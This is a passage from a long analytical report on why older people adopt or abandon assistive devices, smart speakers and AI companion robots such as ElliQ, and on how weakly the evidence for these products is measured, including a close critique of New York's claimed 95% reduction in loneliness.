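On the first worksheet, Joan says she wants to go back to her Thursday lunch club. She stopped going because her husband no longer drives her and she can't follow the conversation at a crowded table. Her daughter wants someone or something to talk to her mother every day. The robot serves the daughter's goal, but a lift and a hearing test might do more for Joan's.

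The form about past support shows that Joan keeps her hearing aids in a drawer because they whistle. It would make sense to fix the whistling before adding a product that depends on speech. MPT has a separate questionnaire for hearing technology, which AudiologyOnline describes in a study of first-time hearing-aid users. The form about technology shows that Joan likes her amplified telephone but gave up on a tablet that her grandson set up.

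The table shows two sets of answers Joan might give to the rest of the assessment. The first suggests she would stop using the robot, and the second that she might come to depend on it.

| Subject | Answers that warn of abandonment | Answers that may warn of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | She misses half of what the robot says and is tired of asking it to repeat itself | She can follow the robot in a quiet kitchen but can't follow people in a group |
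| Mood | She gets frustrated quickly when machines go wrong | She feels low most evenings and thinks only the robot will help |
| Support | Her daughter wants the robot more than she does | She has nobody to talk to on most days and expects that to continue |
| Routine | She can't think when she would use it | She would have it on all day, including Thursdays |
| Expected benefit | She thinks it is for people worse off than she is | She gives it 60 out of 60 and hopes it will fill her husband's place |

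At least some evidence supports the warnings of abandonment. Poor fit with routine was one of the two items that distinguished users from non-users in the spinal-injury study, and a relative's enthusiasm often caused trouble in the Dutch one. Other research also reports remarks like the one about people who are worse off. Morejon Hernandez, Moyo and Desmond, in *Identity concerns and Older People's Use of Assistive Technology*, reviewed 33 papers and found that older people often put off using devices they associated with frailty. One person who had fallen several times said, "I am not that bad really," and another carried an umbrella instead of a cane.

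The warnings of dependence are more speculative, because MPT was built on the assumption that the danger is too little use. Several of the answers in that column would raise the device score, since Joan expects a great benefit from the robot, is keen to start and can easily fit it into her day. A therapist who looked only at that score would see an excellent match. Joan's loneliness and low mood would appear elsewhere in the questionnaire, but the therapist would have to decide whether they made the high score worrying or simply meant that she has the most to gain. No item covers whether she would be distressed without the robot or find it hard to limit her use, which would be signs of emotional dependence.

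A trial would help with both risks. If Joan borrows the robot for a month, the therapist can see whether she still switches it on in the fourth week, whether she went to the lunch club, and how she feels when it has to go back. Some disappointment would be normal, but it would be more serious if she refused to part with it or had stopped answering the telephone.

The follow-up score could still mislead. Suppose Joan expected a benefit of 30 out of 60 and reports 50 after three months. The robot has helped her more than she expected, but she may also be seeing fewer people, and not necessarily because she prefers the robot. One man in the Dutch study could look after himself with a microwave, and his children invited him to dinner less often than he would have liked. Joan's daughter might likewise feel able to visit less. Repeating the questions about family and friends could help the therapist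 notice this, but the support scale has low reliability, so a small change in its score would be weak evidence, and the therapist should ask Joan directly who has visited.

### When not using a device is reasonable

Joan might also say no for reasons that have little to do with her hearing or her mood. In *Minor Resistance*, Hsueh, Van Dusen and colleagues (2025) criticise TAM and MPT for encouraging researchers to treat use as proof of a good fit and abandonment as proof of a bad one. They argue that this assumes people choose freely, that use is always desirable and that non-use is a problem to solve. But some people use a device they can hardly operate because an institution has left them no alternative. Others turn down a device that might help because getting it means more forms, assessments or stigma.

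Hsueh and colleagues' evidence comes from eight months of fieldwork at a Seattle charity that lends assistive devices to disabled people and their families. Most of the families are immigrants, refugees or people of colour, and about 90% have low incomes. Many speak little English, while most communication devices are designed for people whose main language is English, so a family may have good reason to leave such a device out of its daily life. Hsueh and colleagues use "minor resistance" for the small, often improvised ways people cope with systems they can't change. The term draws on the political scientist James Scott's work on foot-dragging and feigned ignorance among people with little power. They want designers to worry less about increasing use and more about making it easier to choose.

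Joan might do something similar. She might accept the robot because her daughter is worried, thank her for it, and unplug it after her daughter leaves. In a retention figure, this would count as a failure of matching, though Joan might say she had handled the situation well.

Defenders of MPT can reply that the model already covers much of this. Its second group of factors includes funding and other people's attitudes, its forms include questions about autonomy, and comparing the client's answers with the professional's can expose hidden pressure. Without such questions, Joan's therapist would be more likely to go along with the daughter. It would also be a mistake to treat most non-use as resistance. The Seattle study does not estimate how common resistance is, and in the British dementia survey 81% of the carers who gave reasons said the person could no longer use the device. Someone in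 that position may need help, and would not get it if their non-use were respected as a choice.

I find this reply convincing as a defence of the questions, but less so of the process. Under MPT, the professional identifies problems with acceptance after the trial and plans how to deal with them, which makes it easy to treat a refusal as an obstacle. Recording that a client is short of money also doesn't help them afford a subscription of $40 a month. A service could meet much of the criticism by accepting "no" as a proper result of the assessment and making it easy for clients to change their minds later. For Joan, that might mean being able to return the robot without paying a fee or explaining herself to her daughter.

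## Why do older people stop using voice assistants and home robots?

Older people often say they abandoned a smart speaker or home robot because they never found much use for it. Misunderstood commands, privacy worries, poor hearing and an unwilling spouse also matter, although in the studies so far these have more often reduced use than ended it. The evidence is thin because researchers have mostly studied why people adopt a technology rather than why they abandon it. Gleaton and Catrambone's *A Taxonomy for Understanding the Disuse of Technology by Older Adults* (2026), which sets out to classify the disuse of smart speakers, is a recent exception. The most detailed long-term study of a home robot involved mostly younger people.

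### Six months with a robot rabbit

Karotz is a rabbit-shaped device, 30 centimetres tall, that reads out the news and weather, plays the radio, gives reminders and makes random remarks. In 2012 and 2013, Dutch researchers placed it in 70 homes for up to six months and interviewed one person from each of 21 households up to six times. *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2017) uses these interviews to divide acceptance into six phases.

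| Phase | Time of interview | Interviews | What typically happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Two weeks before delivery | 21 | People look the robot up and imagine what they might do with it |
| Encounter | Day of delivery | 21 | They see it working and compare it with what they expected |
| Adoption | Two weeks after | 18 | They explore it at home and decide whether to use it |
| Adaptation | One month after | 17 | They change it to suit themselves, and the novelty begins to fade |
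| Integration | Two months after | 13 | They settle into routines and stop noticing it |
| Identification | Six months after | 7 | It becomes a personal possession, and some people grow attached to it |

People can be in two phases at once, return to an earlier one or drop out. Even after six months, those who remained talked mostly about adjusting the robot to their needs and fitting it into everyday life, so the researchers doubted that they had fully reached the last phase.

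Fourteen of the 21 participants had left by six months, ten of them after the one-month interview. A study that ended at one month would have reported 81% still taking part, compared with 33% at six months. These figures count interviews, so they don't separate people who stopped using the robot from people who only left the study. But de Graaf and colleagues report that some participants stopped using the robot, and that those who had rejected it had left by the two-month interviews. Participants paid nothing for the robot and could keep it if they finished the study, so buyers might behave differently.

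The study is weak evidence about older people. The paper gives no average age, and only five of the 21 households consisted of older single people or older couples. The participants it quotes were between 19 and 57.

*Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk, 2017) draws on all 70 homes and concludes that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use to attract people, and must do something relevant to their lives to keep them. The interviews suggest that this is because the novelty had gone after two months, and by then the rabbit was competing with phones, radios and tablets that did most of the same things. One 22-year-old student, who used it for the full six months and tried most of its programs, said it was more like a toy and became boring.

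*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2016) found that enjoyment, attractiveness and social presence (the sense that somebody is there) mattered as well as usefulness after people had adopted the robot. Most of those interviewed at six months valued its sociability more than its practical functions, which surprised the researchers. Only seven people were left by then, so this may reflect the kind of people who continued more than their reasons for continuing.

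The 2016 paper also reports that ratings of the robot fell at first and later rose. It attributes the rise to mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Unless the researchers compared only people who stayed throughout, the rise could also come from people leaving. If seven people rate a robot at 8 out of 10 and 14 rate it at 4, the average is 5.3. When the 14 leave, the average rises to 8, even though no one has changed their rating.

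Novelty wears off for some older people too. *Between Fear and Trust* (2022) followed older adults who had Gymmy, an exercise robot, for six weeks. One group, which the paper calls Skeptics, believed that robots would one day be able to control the human race. In the first days they enjoyed Gymmy as much as the group it calls Fans did, but they gradually became bored and frustrated. Some participants found the robot easy and comfortable to use, while others who used it the same way found it too simple.

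Interest can fade much faster than that. *Co-STAR* (2026) describes a week-long home trial of a robot that provides cognitive stimulation therapy, a treatment for dementia based on mental activities. The nine participants completed 31 of the 63 expected sessions, and two lost interest and stopped. But loss of interest accounted for only seven of the 32 missed sessions, and four people asked to keep the robot for longer. One of the four, Esther, completed five sessions even though she couldn't manage the swipe that unlocked the tablet.

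### A speaker with nothing essential to do

The best evidence about older people and smart speakers comes from Trajkova and Martin-Hammond's *Alexa is a Toy* (2020), a study based on focus groups with 38 residents aged 65 and over at a retirement organisation with sites in Maryland, Virginia and Washington, D.C. Thirty-six had owned an Amazon Echo for at least a year, having volunteered for a scheme that provided one. Seven used it daily, 24 used it a little and five had stopped. The other two had never had one.

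The paper counts limited use as non-use, and by that definition 29 of the 36 owners (81%) became non-users. Only five (14%) had stopped using the speaker altogether. Participants' own descriptions were also ambiguous. One asked for the weather every morning and sometimes for piano music, then added, "other than that, I don't use it." A survey might record that person as having stopped, even though the speaker's log would show daily use.

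Neither percentage can be generalized to all older people, because the participants were volunteers, many of them were well educated and well off, and most liked computers. Someone who had given the speaker away in the second month might also have been unwilling to spend an hour discussing it.

The five who stopped said they found no value in the speaker's features. Many limited users felt much the same. They liked it for music or timers but already had other ways of doing everything it did. One preferred an iPhone for the weather because it shows the days ahead. Another said that for a couple with good eyesight the Echo was "more of a toy than a useful necessity".

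Another reason was that many participants thought of the Echo as a device for people less able than themselves, and some feared that relying on it would make them less independent. One man with impaired vision had found a use for it that the others lacked. He could no longer see the clock or read the community's newsletter, so every day he asked the Echo for the time and the day's events.

Other people in the home can also make a speaker harder to use. One woman turned hers off with its physical switch whenever her husband was in because he worried about privacy. Another participant's wife would not allow the Echo in the bedroom. A third man could not use his because the voice frightened his wife, who had an anxiety disorder and was always home when he was. A participant with hearing aids had to keep turning the volume up, then back down for a wife with acute hearing. People who live alone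 avoid these conflicts, but they have nobody at home to help when the speaker gets a request wrong.

### What errors do to everyday use

In *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone* (2026), Tang, Suzuki and colleagues studied people in that position. They installed an Echo Dot and a smart light bulb in the homes of 13 people who lived alone in the American Midwest. The participants' average age was 76, 12 were women, and none had used a voice assistant before. The researchers interviewed them after eight weeks.

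Having to phrase requests exactly frustrated eight of the 13 participants. One woman learned to say "turn off the alarm" because "cancel the alarm" deleted the recurring alarm, which she then had to set again. She also used an alarm to remember her medicines, so deleting it by mistake could make her miss a dose. When she asked how to spell "puree", she got "parade". Another participant would try rephrasing a request and then give up.

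They usually gave up on a request rather than on the speaker. By the end of the eight weeks, 11 of the 13 had made the speaker part of their daily routine, mostly for alarms, weather, music and lists. They seem to have learned from repeated errors which few things were worth asking for. Grigorovich, Harris and colleagues found something similar in the first month of a six-month study, *Exploring integration and use of voice assistants with older adults over time*. Their 20 participants had a Google Nest Hub, a speaker with a screen, and dealt with its failures by concentrating on the features they liked and learning one feature at a time.

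The same study gives another reason to distrust first impressions. Before installation, all 20 participants expected the assistant to be easy to use and helpful in several ways. The Technology Acceptance Model relies on these two beliefs. A month later, common problems included trouble with speech recognition and being too busy to use the assistant as much as planned. It is unclear how much they used it, because the reported standard deviation of 324 queries is too large for a range of 14 to 277.

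Errors may make people more likely to stop using a voice assistant outside a study. Tang and colleagues set up the equipment, coached people in the commands and checked in every week. One participant said she would probably have been very frustrated if she had been left to set up the speaker herself. Most households that buy a speaker get no such help, although five participants had children or grandchildren who introduced them to the technology.

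The speaker mostly disappointed participants as a companion. All 13 described it primarily as a tool, and 12 reported no change in how connected they felt to other people. The paper's title comes from a participant who received a personal greeting, tried to reply and found that the exchange was over. Another had hoped for "more of a person feeling". Yet 12 participants appreciated having a voice in the house, and average scores on a short loneliness questionnaire improved from 6.62 to 7.92, where 9 is the least lonely. Tang and colleagues do not claim that the speaker produced this improvement, which could have other causes because the study had no comparison group and researchers contacted participants every week.

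### How the reasons compare with those for older devices

People stop using both smart speakers and hearing aids when the devices work poorly or don't fit their routines. Pride is also a factor in both literatures. The residents who thought the Echo was for people with worse eyesight resemble the person in the earlier research who carried an umbrella instead of a cane.

Changing needs, though, can either end or encourage use. In the British survey of dementia carers, decline was the main reason for giving a device up, while people in the retirement community expected decline to give them a reason to start. Both are possible because failing eyesight makes a talking device more useful, but deafness or advanced dementia makes it less useful. To predict abandonment, a service would have to ask which ability a person is losing.

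Speakers and robots also face more competition. Someone who can't walk unaided has few substitutes for a walking frame, but a phone or radio can do almost everything an Echo does. Robot animals can compete with real pets. *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of robots in real homes, most of them with older people. In one study, relatives said two people were less interested in PARO, the robot seal, because they preferred to play with their dogs. *Understanding changes and stability in the long term use*, which covers older people's technology in general, lists competition from alternatives as one of the forces that disrupt use, along with social influence and changes in personal needs.

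In *Mixed-method long-term robot usage*, older adults hosted social robots at home for between one and 12 months. Guilt affected whether they used the robots, as did the robot's persona and whether it acted without being asked. The research on mobility aids has no obvious parallel to this guilt. People may feel guilty about wasting any expensive gift, including a hearing aid, but a script like Hyodol's, about waiting all day for its owner, could add to that guilt.

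### What a language model can and can't fix

Difficulty with wording is the problem language models are most likely to have solved. Tang and colleagues attribute much of it to the way commercial assistants match a request to a command and give one reply. A language model can work out that someone who says "cancel the alarm" at seven in the morning probably wants it to stop now and ring again tomorrow. It can also carry on from what the person just said, as Tang's participants wanted. How much this helps older people over months is still uncertain, and Zubatiy and colleagues' Robin project is too new to settle it.

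A voice assistant that can interpret loose wording can still mishear the words themselves. The speaker that offered "parade" for "puree" had misheard the sound, and speech recognition was also a common problem in Grigorovich and colleagues' study. A language model can sometimes infer the intended word from its context, but a request of a single word provides little context.

Older users can also have trouble hearing the device, and a better language model doesn't make its voice easier to hear. The participant with hearing aids in the retirement community wanted to adjust the Echo's pitch because he could no longer hear higher frequencies. His complaint dates from 2020, but Naver still mentioned loud televisions as an obstacle in its 2026 account of its telephone companion. Longer conversations could make this worse, because a person can guess at the missing words in a weather forecast, but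 doing so for ten minutes is tiring.

Conversation might supply the purpose that many people could not find for these devices. Someone who lives alone and wants to talk could use the speaker for company, which a phone's weather app doesn't offer. But company isn't a reason for everyone. Many of the retirement community's residents had full social lives, and some of Grigorovich and colleagues' participants were out too often to use the assistant as planned. Benjamin, one of the four people who asked to keep the *Co-STAR* robot, said he would use it if he learned new things, so fluent conversation alone might not keep him using it.

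It is harder to judge whether a language model would solve the problem of repetition. One of Tang's participants found "the routineness of her responses" demotivating, and had asked unsuccessfully for the news without the financial part. A language model should be able to follow that instruction and vary its phrasing. But it may still ask the same questions about sleep and breakfast every morning, and users will soon notice even if the wording changes. Memory of earlier conversations would help, provided it carries over when equipment is replaced. A participant in *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* was confused when a replacement unit restarted its count of days since activation.

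Privacy is a bigger problem for companions that remember what users tell them. The Echo owners who worried about eavesdropping had mostly told it to play music. A companion that remembers a widow's grief, her falls and her quarrels with her son holds far more information that she might not want a company to have. More recent focus groups suggest that this kind of distrust can still lead people to stop using a device entirely. *Smart home technology to support engagement in everyday activities while ageing* describes a participant in their fifties who had permanently taken down a monitoring camera because the household didn't trust the security of its data. Participants were willing to share health readings with professionals, so who receives the information may matter as much as how much a device collects.

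### When refusal is good judgement

Some older people may be right to stop using a technology, or never to start. *The Wisdom of Older Technology (Non)Users* reports on group interviews with 14 people aged 66 to 86 around Dundee, Scotland. All of them used email and the web but were selective about everything else, and the paper argues that their choices were deliberate and often sensible.

Some people, for example, said they didn't trust online banking, but further questions showed that they didn't trust themselves to use it safely. They now had to do work that a trained clerk had once done, and face the consequences of pressing the wrong button. According to the paper, they were right to worry, since it is unclear which mistakes a customer can undo. Others refused a technology because it would replace something they valued. One woman would not pay her road tax online because she wanted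 to keep the post office open, and for some people a trip to the shops was the main social event of the day.

The paper also suggests that older people use their age as a polite excuse for avoiding technology they object to. A retired teacher who disapproved of the pressure Facebook puts on young people could stay off it without an argument, because nobody expects older people to use it. If this is common, researchers who take "I'm too old" at face value will overestimate how many people find a device too difficult and underestimate how many object to it.

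The same argument applies to AI companions. A man might turn down a talking robot because he suspects that his son will visit less once it arrives, and he can judge that better than the manufacturer can. Others object to the whole idea. In *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper*, a few participants, most of them older, rejected the humanoid robot for themselves but did not object to other people using it. One refused even to watch a video of it. This is a preference about how to live, which people can have without trying the robot first.

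A deliberate decision can still be mistaken. The Dundee interviews concerned the internet, and the paper does not follow the 14 people to see whether their refusals served them well. People are also bad at predicting how they will feel about a robot. De Graaf, in *Living with robots*, found that people were at first reluctant to form a relationship with one and denied that they would, but after living with it some said they had a relationship of some kind. That counts in favour of a trial only if the relationship is good for them.

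Timing is a more practical objection. Many people in the retirement community reasonably planned to do without the Echo until their sight or mobility failed, but learning to use it takes time. Eight weeks was not enough for some of Tang's participants, although all 13 had passed a screening test for significant cognitive impairment. One had only got into using the speaker in the last few weeks. Someone who waits until their memory is failing may find it too late to learn. One resident had joined the Echo scheme for this reason, wanting to be "knowledgeable before I have to". A person who prepares in this way may barely use the speaker for years, and anyone judging by the usage log alone would mistake a sensible precaution for a failed product.

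## How are AI companions for older people evaluated now?

Much of the evidence that AI companions help older people comes from usage logs and from surveys of people who still have the product. New York State's ElliQ programme is the main example. State officials say that recipients interact with the robot more than 30 times a day and that the programme has reduced loneliness by 95%. The loneliness figure is almost certainly a garbled survey result, and neither figure measures how many people stopped using the robot. Other studies have measured loneliness more carefully, a few with a comparison group, but most followed people for three months or less.

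### Where New York's robots went

New York's Office for the Aging announced in May 2022 that it would give away more than 800 ElliQ robots, according to WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023). Published counts of the robots placed differ. *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years* (Fry, 2023) put the number at more than 300 of a planned 834 in September 2023. Newsday reported that year that more than 800 people had received one, but that may be the number the state had ordered. By December, the office had distributed 750 of the 900 it had acquired, according to *Chatty new AI-based companion robots are being used to helps seniors fight* (Spencer, 2023). *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?*, The Star's reprint of a 2024 New York Times story, gives a figure of roughly 900 from Dor Skuler, the chief executive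 of Intuition Robotics.

All of these are counts of robots handed out, not robots in use. The programme is now a regular item in the state budget, at about $700,000 a year. If that pays for 900 robots, each costs about $780 a year. If only half of them were in use, the state would be paying about $1,560 a year for each robot in use.

Local agencies choose the recipients. In Dutchess County, case managers ask questions such as "How often do you feel that no one really knows you well?" They also consult any caregivers and exclude people with dementia. Recipients need electricity and stable Wi-Fi, and they must speak English because the robot is available only in that language (Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026)).

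These rules are sensible for a service, but they make the results harder to interpret. If an agency picks people because they feel lonely, some will be going through an unusually bad few months and would have felt better later without a robot. Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old in Pearl River, had lost her husband of 65 years about six months before her ElliQ arrived. She told Fry she wondered whether she "could have made it" without the robot. She may be right, but grief often eases over that period anyway, and only a comparison with similar people who had no robot could separate the two effects. Excluding people with dementia also removes a group likely to stop using a device because they can no longer manage it.

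Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness at Northwell Health, told WAMC that lonelier people tend to want less contact with others, so a robot could make the social lives of very lonely people worse. If so, choosing recipients with a loneliness questionnaire would direct robots to the people most at risk of harm as well as those with the most to gain.

### Is loneliness down by 95%?

The 95% figure has appeared in at least three forms. Greg Olsen, who runs the Office for the Aging, told WAMC that the programme had produced a 95% reduction in loneliness. Fry, also relying on Olsen, wrote that 95% of users reported less loneliness. The Star quotes the office's report, in which 95% of users call the robots "helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being".

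If 95% of users report that a robot reduced their loneliness, that does not mean their loneliness fell by 95%. A widow who now cries three nights a week instead of every night might well call the robot helpful and report a reduction, though her loneliness has fallen by less than that.

The Star's version is by far the most likely to be right, since it quotes the report's wording. Two weaker sources support it. *Can robots help cure loneliness?*, a newsletter item from The Hustle, says 96% of owners found ElliQ helpful at reducing loneliness, and Best of AI, a site that summarises news articles, says the state reported that 59% found it "very helpful". If both are accurate, more than a third of users chose a weaker answer than "very helpful". The office also gave the results of its earlier robot-pet scheme as a share of people, saying that loneliness fell among 70% of participants.

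The scoring of the standard UCLA Loneliness Scale is also evidence against the literal reading. The scale has 20 items, each scored from 1 to 4, so totals range from 20 to 80. Even someone who went from the loneliest possible score (80) to the least lonely (20) would show a fall of only 75%.

In a company post, *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (2024), Intuition Robotics repeats the claim of a 95% reduction in loneliness and asks, "What does that mean exactly?" It answers that people used ElliQ more than 30 times a day, six times a week, and that 75% of interactions related to well-being. Neither number measures loneliness, so the post leaves the 95% figure unexplained. The claim was still circulating in 2026, when Small wrote in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* that New York had reported a 95% reduction among people who used the robot for at least 30 days.

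More recent figures are easier to interpret but have similar limits. According to LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, a later state report found that ElliQ improved quality of life for 90% of participants over two years of data. ElliQ's website advertises figures of 94% for quality of life and 73% for feeling more connected with friends and community. All of these are percentages of people who answered a question, so they depend on who was asked.

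### The people who answered

New York's 95% comes from 107 older adults who had owned the robot for at least 30 days. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), a paper by academics and Intuition Robotics staff, gives that number and also reports a larger survey. The larger survey, which had no comparison group, covered 15 programmes run by healthcare and ageing organisations in the United States and Canada, including New York's. Some of the 107 took part in it.

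Of 278 users approached, 173 (62%) responded. Among them, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely in the robot's company, 74% rated their quality of life as better or very much better than before it arrived, and 56% agreed that it helped them connect to other people.

Respondents had used the robot on more days than non-respondents. The paper acknowledges that this could bias the results and recommends following up with the non-respondents. About 138 respondents said they felt less lonely with the robot. The true share among everyone approached could be anywhere from 50%, if none of the 105 non-respondents would have agreed, to 87%, if all of them would have. It is probably below 80%, because people who use a robot less have usually found it less helpful.

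A bigger omission is people who stopped using the robot within 30 days, because the survey went only to those with at least 30 days of use. This excluded group could be large, since people in the rehabilitation studies often gave up their devices early.

The robot, ElliQ, also asked the questions itself. Broadbent and colleagues chose a seven-item questionnaire because they considered the alternatives too complex for users. Having ElliQ present it was convenient, but people may be reluctant to tell a talking robot that it hasn't helped, especially if they are fond of it. The wording on loneliness also makes a positive answer easy, because someone can feel less lonely while the robot is talking but just as lonely over the week as a whole.

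The paper's respondents used an earlier version of ElliQ, whose conversation was more limited than it is now. Intuition Robotics updates the software every three or four weeks, and newer versions may hold people's interest for longer or be harder to stop using. Broadbent and colleagues called for randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a robot, but no such trial of ElliQ appears to have followed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) covers 32 studies published since 2020 and describes several studies of companion robots, but none of ElliQ.

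### Thirty-seven interactions a day

Reported usage figures for ElliQ have been high. Fry reported an average of 33.6 interactions a day in September 2023, and WAMC reported 37 in the same month. Skuler told Spencer that the average user still interacted with the robot more than 30 times a day six months after receiving it. This average would be strong evidence against a novelty effect if it covered everyone who had received a robot six months earlier.

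The average of 37 interactions a day probably leaves out inactive users. Hoodline, a local news site that writes partly with AI and is a weak source, describes it as the average for "active users". Suppose New York has placed 900 robots and active users average 37 interactions a day. The table shows how little we can learn about the programme from that average.

| Robots still active | Average per active user | Total interactions a day | Average per robot placed |
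|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 37 | 29,600 | 33 |
| 300 | 37 | 11,100 | 12 |

The company could report 37 in either case. As in the example of the city's dolls, the average can rise while people are giving up. The company's figure has since risen to about 50 a day, which could be because the conversation improved or because people who only asked about the weather stopped using the companion.

Leaving out inactive days would have a similar effect. Survey respondents in the 2024 paper had been registered for just over nine months on average but had used the robot for about seven. The least frequent user had been active on 17.9% of days, or a little more than one day a week. If the daily average includes only active days, this person could still appear to talk to ElliQ 30 times a day.

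The number of interactions also doesn't measure how substantial each one is. Hoodline reports a total of about 23 minutes a day, or an average of about 37 seconds for each of the 37 interactions. Many may be replies to "good morning" or to a reminder to drink water. Because ElliQ starts conversations itself, the count depends partly on how often the company has programmed it to speak.

There is some evidence that use falls with time. According to Best of AI's summary, the state's report found that engagement declined. That doesn't contradict Skuler if he was describing people who remained active. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some people have had an ElliQ since the trial version of 2019, but this doesn't show how common long-term use is. About 200 people tested that version in 2018 and 2019. The company could report how many of them still use one, which would be more informative than interviews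 with those who do.

Behaviour that an agency would not want to encourage can also raise average use. Martha Lipham, who uses a wheelchair and lives in senior housing in Elmira, told WAMC that she had skipped bingo night to stay home and talk to ElliQ because she liked ElliQ more than the people she played with.

### People who said no or sent it back

New York's published results do not include the number of people who declined an ElliQ or returned one. The closest thing to a record is an anecdote from Leslie Rosado-Butler, a caseworker in Suffolk County, who described two clients to Newsday. A 90-year-old woman who lives alone loves the robot, but Rosado-Butler took one away from a man with cognitive problems because it didn't suit him. If he had it for less than 30 days, a survey like New York's would have left him out, and the success rate for these two clients would have appeared to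 be 100% instead of 50%.

Intuition Robotics probably has better records. When a user dies or no longer wants the robot, it goes back to the company, which resets it and sends it to somebody else. The company must therefore know how many robots have come back, though not necessarily why. The reason matters because a return after a death doesn't indicate dissatisfaction. Reuse also complicates the count of placements, since 900 robots could eventually serve well over 900 people.

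Sources document people's objections to ElliQ better than they document how many people hold them. Some people in the 2024 paper's programmes were hesitant about having a robot at home, and others were surprised or annoyed when it started conversations several times a day. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which older people found such robots rude, intrusive or patronising, or felt that the robots threatened their independence. The Hustle mentions one person who expected to become annoyed enough to attack ElliQ with an axe. Users who spoke to Spencer complained more mildly that ElliQ was sometimes too chatty, and they could reduce this in the settings.

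Some users like the robot but are still disappointed by it. Rosemary Uzzo, an active woman in Westchester, enjoyed having ElliQ read poetry to her but wanted more facts and history than it could offer. "Maybe she isn't for the Rosemarys of the world," she told WAMC. Uzzo might keep using the robot for years or stop next month, and asking her whether it is helpful would not show which.

Simon Coghlan and Jenny Waycott found a similar range of opinion when they interviewed older people about companion robots. Some welcomed the idea of an ElliQ, but the researchers warned programmes like New York's that others might reject one (University of Melbourne). A programme that recorded refusals could find out how common they are among the people it serves.

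### Studies that compared groups

The most useful design in Zhang and Qin's review is a two-month trial with 60 older people living alone, 30 with an AI care robot and 30 in a control group. Changes in social isolation, loneliness and depression all favoured the robot group. In interviews, participants attributed the benefits to companionship, a sense that somebody was there, the return of a daily routine and more confidence in their own abilities.

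This is better evidence than New York's, because a general tendency for lonely people to improve would have shown up in both groups. But 60 people is a small sample, and those with robots knew they had them, so receiving something new and getting attention from researchers may alone have lifted their mood. The trial also lasted only two months, about the time it took for the novelty of the Karotz rabbit to wear off for its Dutch users, so it may have ended just as sustaining use became harder.

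Randomised trials are feasible in this field. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* describes one among older people living in the community in Japan and cites three earlier ones in care facilities.

Results for Hyodol, the South Korean doll, are less encouraging. Researchers used data from the doll to sort its users into three types by how they engaged with it. Loneliness and depression scores fell in some groups, but the changes were not statistically significant. The doll may still help, since a small study could easily have missed a modest effect. On this evidence, though, records of how people stroke the doll and talk to it are not a reliable substitute for asking them how they feel.

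Studies of smart speakers are similarly difficult to interpret. In a study of 291 older people living alone, those who used an AI speaker frequently were less lonely two months later. Frequent use may have reduced their loneliness, but people who are recovering from a bad spell may also have more energy to chat. Depression also fell among occasional users, which suggests that heavy use was not necessary for that improvement or that something other than the speaker caused it.

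A 12-week study gave 50 people with chronic pain one of two voice-assistant routines, each done twice a day. Loneliness fell significantly among those given the enhanced routine. This result can help a designer choose between the routines, but the study can't show how participants would have fared without a voice assistant, because everyone had one.

In an eight-week experiment with 110 older people living alone, those who felt more strongly that a chatbot was present reported greater resilience in their relationships, but the effect on isolation was not significant. A three-month study of 120 people who used a voice chatbot found improvements in both anxiety and loneliness. Zhang and Qin conclude that the technology is promising but not consistently effective, though they did not assess the quality of any of these studies.

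Some of the studies report how many participants stayed to the end, which is easily confused with how many kept using the product. In a four-week test of a voice companion in care facilities, 23 of 28 participants completed the follow-up. Another study used AI-generated pictures to prompt memories in two care homes and reported 85% retention among 34 people over 60 days, which is impressive for a study in long-term care. But a resident whom staff bring to a session doesn't have to decide each morning whether to switch a robot on, as someone at home does.

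Talking Buddy, the Korean telephone service, needs to be evaluated separately as an alarm and as a remedy for loneliness. When an alert from the software gets a vomiting woman to hospital, as it did for Chung Yun-hee, the benefit is clear without a control group. To judge the service as an alarm, a city would also need to know how many emergencies it missed and how many false alerts it sent. No single call can demonstrate an effect on loneliness. Naver's figure of tens of thousands of people receiving calls measures the service's reach, but not how many of them would miss it.

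### Three days with a voice agent

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI does what its designers intended, a question mostly left untested in the earlier studies. The AI was ARC, a program that talks with older people on a tablet. ARC is more structured than a typical companion. Each session has a goal, such as planning an enjoyable activity or looking back on one's life, and a set of steps taken from established therapies.

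Eighty older adults used ARC remotely for three days and completed 473 sessions, an average of almost six each. Sessions lasted an average of six minutes. Participants rated ARC usable and acceptable and said they intended to use it.

The researchers examined the conversations and found that ARC rarely strayed from its programme but often left parts of it out. A session about someone's past is meant to include remembering, reflecting and drawing the memories together, so an incomplete one might draw out a good story and end without the other steps. ARC also made only modest use of the information it had about each person. A satisfaction survey would have missed both problems, because someone who enjoyed the chat would not know that a step was missing.

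Viranda and colleagues describe the study as formative and say that it did not test clinical effectiveness. Its results on use need the same caution, because three days is too short for novelty to wear off. They call the conversations "sustained", meaning that they went back and forth many times, not that use continued for months. As with the Technology Acceptance Model, a stated intention to use ARC is a weak guide to who would still be talking to it months later.

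Better conversation doesn't guarantee better companionship, either. Zhang and Qin describe a companion robot whose designers switched it to GPT-4o, which is from the same family of models that ARC uses. The robot then answered faster, and people found it more natural and easier to use, but their ratings of its companionship hardly changed.

### What each evaluation measured

The table compares five of these evaluations. A dash means the published accounts give no result. The entries for the care-robot trial and the Hyodol study come from Zhang and Qin's summaries.

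| Measure | New York programme | 2024 ElliQ survey | Care-robot trial | Hyodol study | ARC study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake | About 900 robots handed out, refusals not given | — | 30 people given a robot | — | 80 people took part |
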